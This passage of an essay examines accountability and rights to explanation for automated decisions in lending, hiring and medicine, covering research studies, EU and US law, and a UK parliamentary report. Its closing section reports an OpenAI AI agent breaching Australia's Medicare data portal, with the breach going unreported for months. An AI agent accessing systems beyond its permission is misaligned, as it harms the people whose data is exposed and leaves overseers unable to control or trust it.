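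Kiener acknowledges that this creates a dilemma, because nobody can question everyone who contributed, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. He suggests that some of them could volunteer, since it isn't unfair to question someone who has agreed to answer. But few people are likely to volunteer when a lawsuit might follow. The law's more dependable solution is to assign the duty to a particular role in advance. If every lender knows that it must answer for its program's refusals, it isn't arbitrary to question the lender.

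Kiener's account also requires little of the answer. The lorry driver may have nothing to say except that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. This could mean a lot to the parents, who already know how their child died. A rejected applicant who heard the same from her bank would still not know why it had rejected her. Kiener says that being answerable doesn't require a detailed explanation, so his argument gives her somebody to question but not the reasons for the decision.

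### A person who can overrule the program

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want to close the gap in blame as well. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert rejects April, a black applicant, because of her race and sex, and he is plainly to blame. His company then installs an automatic system that ranks April last for the same reason, but this time no person has excluded her.

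They give two reasons why somebody should be open to blame. Herbert will take more care if he can get into trouble for a bad decision. And unlike the victim of a natural disaster, April was harmed by a system that people built and used, so she should be able to demand that one of them admit the wrong and apologise.

Blaming the developers won't always work, since they may have been unable to foresee this particular result. The system might even be the fairest anyone could build, performing well in general but unavoidably producing a few unfair rankings. Baum and colleagues therefore want the system only to recommend and Herbert to decide. They make exceptions when the stakes are low or there is no time for a person to think, as in some driving emergencies.

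But putting Herbert in charge isn't enough. If you turn on a light and a freak wiring fault electrocutes your neighbour, you aren't to blame, because you couldn't have known that would happen. Similarly, if Herbert follows a recommendation without being able to tell that it depends on race, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. To be responsible for the discrimination, he needs an explanation of the recommendation, preferably one that gives reasons he can weigh against his own.

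Without such an explanation, Herbert might take the blame for a machine he couldn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator at the wheel. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators.

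### Clinicians with a biased assistant

The proposal to give Herbert explanations assumes they will help him notice a bad recommendation. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a similar assumption in medicine in 2023, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing trouble, and asked them whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

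For some cases, the clinicians also saw a program's diagnosis. The researchers had deliberately biased some versions of the program, for example toward diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the program. With a biased version, the map could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians.

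| Help given | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Ordinary program | 75.9% |
| Ordinary program with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased program | 61.7% |
| Biased program with heat maps | 63.9% |

The biased program lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The heat maps reduced that loss by only about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A hospital that relied on its doctors to catch the program's mistakes would have been better off without it.

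Baum and colleagues have in mind explanations that state reasons, not heat maps. A doctor might well object to the sentence "this is pneumonia because the patient is 83" but miss the same mistake in a patch of colour on an X-ray. Explanations in words can mislead too. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's answer whether or not it was right. The tasks included judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test, where people could read the reasons.

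These experiments show that a company can't assume Herbert can know about a bias just because an explanation appeared on his screen, and it would be unfair to blame him on that assumption. He might still learn to use explanations well with training, more time or a checklist.

### A sealed envelope

Some kinds of accountability may not require explanations. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its owner to account. Reading the code often won't reveal how the program behaves, and it can't prove that the owner used that program in a particular case. Publishing it may also expose private data or help people cheat.

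They propose checking whether the bank followed a proper procedure, meaning that it fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. Cryptography can help with this even when the rule is secret:

1. Before it takes applications, the bank combines its program with a secret random number, runs the result through a public scrambling function, and publishes the short string that comes out.
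2. Nobody can recover the program from the string, and the bank can't feasibly find another program that produces the same string. The string therefore works like a sealed envelope.
3. When the bank refuses an applicant, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics which shows that the program in the envelope produces this decision from her file, without revealing the program.
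4. If she sues, a court can order the bank to open the envelope and check its contents.

A bank that secretly used a harsher rule for some applicants, or replaced its program after a complaint, could not produce the proofs. In principle, this works for both an unreadable network and a short list of rules, though the proofs take much more computing for a large network.

Records and testing can make up for much of what a missing explanation would have provided. A bank can keep a copy of every version of its program, log the data used for each decision, and let outsiders compare outcomes between groups. Such comparisons can expose a fault without explaining any single decision. In 2011, the US State Department cancelled the results of its visa lottery because about 90% of the winners had applied in the first two days of a month-long registration period. The application dates showed that the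 draw wasn't random, without anyone having to work out why a particular applicant had lost.

This helps a single rejected applicant much less. A rule that refuses everybody from district 9 may pass the cryptographic test, because the bank fixed it in advance and applied it to everyone. The proof also doesn't check whether the applicant's file is accurate. If the bank recorded a payment as missed when she had made it, the proof will still correctly show that the program refused an applicant with that record.

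Outcome audits can also miss unfair treatment. Suppose a bank approves 80% of white women and black men, but only 40% of black women and white men, and the four groups are the same size and equally creditworthy. The bank then approves 60% of applicants of each race and 60% of each sex, so an audit by race or by sex would find no disparity. A black woman whom the bank has refused would wrongly conclude from either audit that it treats people like her fairly. Auditors can look at the four groups separately, but finer divisions leave fewer people in each group to compare. Even a perfect audit would show only how often the bank is wrong about people like her, so she still wouldn't know whether her own refusal was a mistake.

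### A phone contract for €10 a month

European law gives some rejected people a right to more than this. In the leading case, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her as insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to tell her about the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret. It had told her that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her, but an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this wasn't enough. The firm told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done its duty.

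CK then sued to have the ruling enforced. The court in Vienna noticed that the score the firm had disclosed to her suggested very good credit, while the assessment it had actually supplied to the phone company led the company to refuse her. If so, the explanation CK received was unfaithful and didn't even fit the decision.

The European judges ruled that under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be short and understandable, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the firm from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which would be a counterfactual explanation. A list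 of SHAP values wouldn't serve the same purpose, because it doesn't reliably show how a change in her data would affect the result.

The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, but CK can't check that by reading it. The Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in its answer on trade secrets. It ruled that EU law doesn't allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A firm that thinks the information is protected must instead give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Officials can therefore compare the explanation with the firm's records, but they need the kind of records that Kroll and colleagues recommend.

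The ruling also partly answers Kiener's dilemma. Out of everyone who had contributed to the refusal, the legal obligation fell on the firm that had processed CK's data. But more than five years after the Austrian ruling in her favour, the European judges sent the case back to Vienna for a decision on what the firm had to provide.

The right covers only decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing, so an employer might try to avoid it by having Herbert approve every recommendation. The same court had limited this workaround in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

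The judges also didn't say what happens if nobody can give an explanation that is both short and faithful, as may happen when a large language model reads a loan file. Since complexity is no excuse, a cautious lender should probably conclude that it can't let such a model make these decisions alone.

### A right waiting for its date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, if they significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human makes the final decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the duty falls on the organisation that used the system,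 not the company that built it.

The right's practical effect is currently unclear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But in July the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses most relevant here, which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says include employment and credit assessment. The amendment did not change Article 86, so on paper the right to an explanation seems to apply already, even though the rules that determine which systems it covers are not yet in effect.

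A second provision, which may matter for longer, generally exempts a high-risk system that a private company put into service before the new date, unless the company later changes the design significantly. A bank that installs its lending program in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. A loan applicant could still rely on the right that CK won, but only if the decision was automated enough.

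### The reasons on an American refusal

American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The duty applies whether a program or a person made the decision, and in that respect it is broader than CK's right. It doesn't cover job applicants, however. A lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

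The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of the regulation, said in 2022 guidance that lenders can't escape this duty by using an algorithm too complex for them to understand. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on that guidance.

The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons a lender gives must describe factors it really considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender needn't say how a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hadn't lived at her address long enough. So she may not learn what to change, which is what the European judges suggested telling CK.

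The lender also has some choice over which reasons to give. For point-scoring systems, the commentary accepts a comparison with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. The two can produce different answers:

| | Income points | Residence points |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected applicant | 20 | 5 |
| Average of those who just passed | 24 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 12 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 4 points short on income and 10 on residence, so the main reason is residence. Compared with everybody, she is 15 short on income and 7 on residence, so the main reason is income. Both statements are true of a scoring system anyone could read. The first comparison is probably more useful to her, but the regulation doesn't require it.

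### Who should carry the duty in Britain

All of these laws require the organisation that makes or supplies the assessment to explain it, even if someone else built the program. This helps the applicant, who usually doesn't know who the developer is. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights worries about what happens when developers escape responsibility altogether.

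The committee, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, published its report in September. It found that powerful developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot or prevent harm. It also found that many regulators cover parts of the problem but none coordinates their work, so some people who are harmed will be unable to get redress. The committee called for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. These recommendations to the government don't change anybody's rights.

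The bank and the developer can both be held responsible. The bank could owe the applicant an explanation, while the developer owes the bank and the regulator the access and test results they need to check that explanation. If the bank were solely responsible, it might be able to tell the applicant only what the developer chose to disclose.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

A right to an explanation is supposed to help people contest bad decisions, but it could discourage them from doing so. Researchers at University College Dublin found in 2026 that explanations increased people's trust in rulings that went against them and made them less likely to appeal.

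People sometimes accept a reason that explains nothing. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier to copy five pages. When the person gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person said "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, about as many as with a real reason. The empty reason made no difference when the request was for twenty pages. Applicants may well read a bank's reasons more critically, because a mortgage matters much more than a place in a queue.

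A fall in appeals isn't necessarily a bad sign, because some refusals are right and a good explanation will convince people of that. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and 30 people appeal, including 10 of the 20. After the bank starts giving explanations, only 15 appeal. If those 15 still include the 10, the explanations have prevented pointless appeals. If they include just 3 of the 10, the explanations have also deterred people who were wrongly refused. The total is 15 either way, so to tell the difference a regulator would have to re-examine a sample of the refusals that nobody contested.

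### The Medicare portal

Holding someone accountable also requires knowing that something went wrong. In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

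Matthias's gap doesn't explain this failure. The agent couldn't answer for the breach, but an identifiable company was behind the agent, and the government could have demanded an account from that company as soon as it knew about the breach. The government had no reason to ask until September, so even a perfect explanation of the agent's behaviour would have made no difference.
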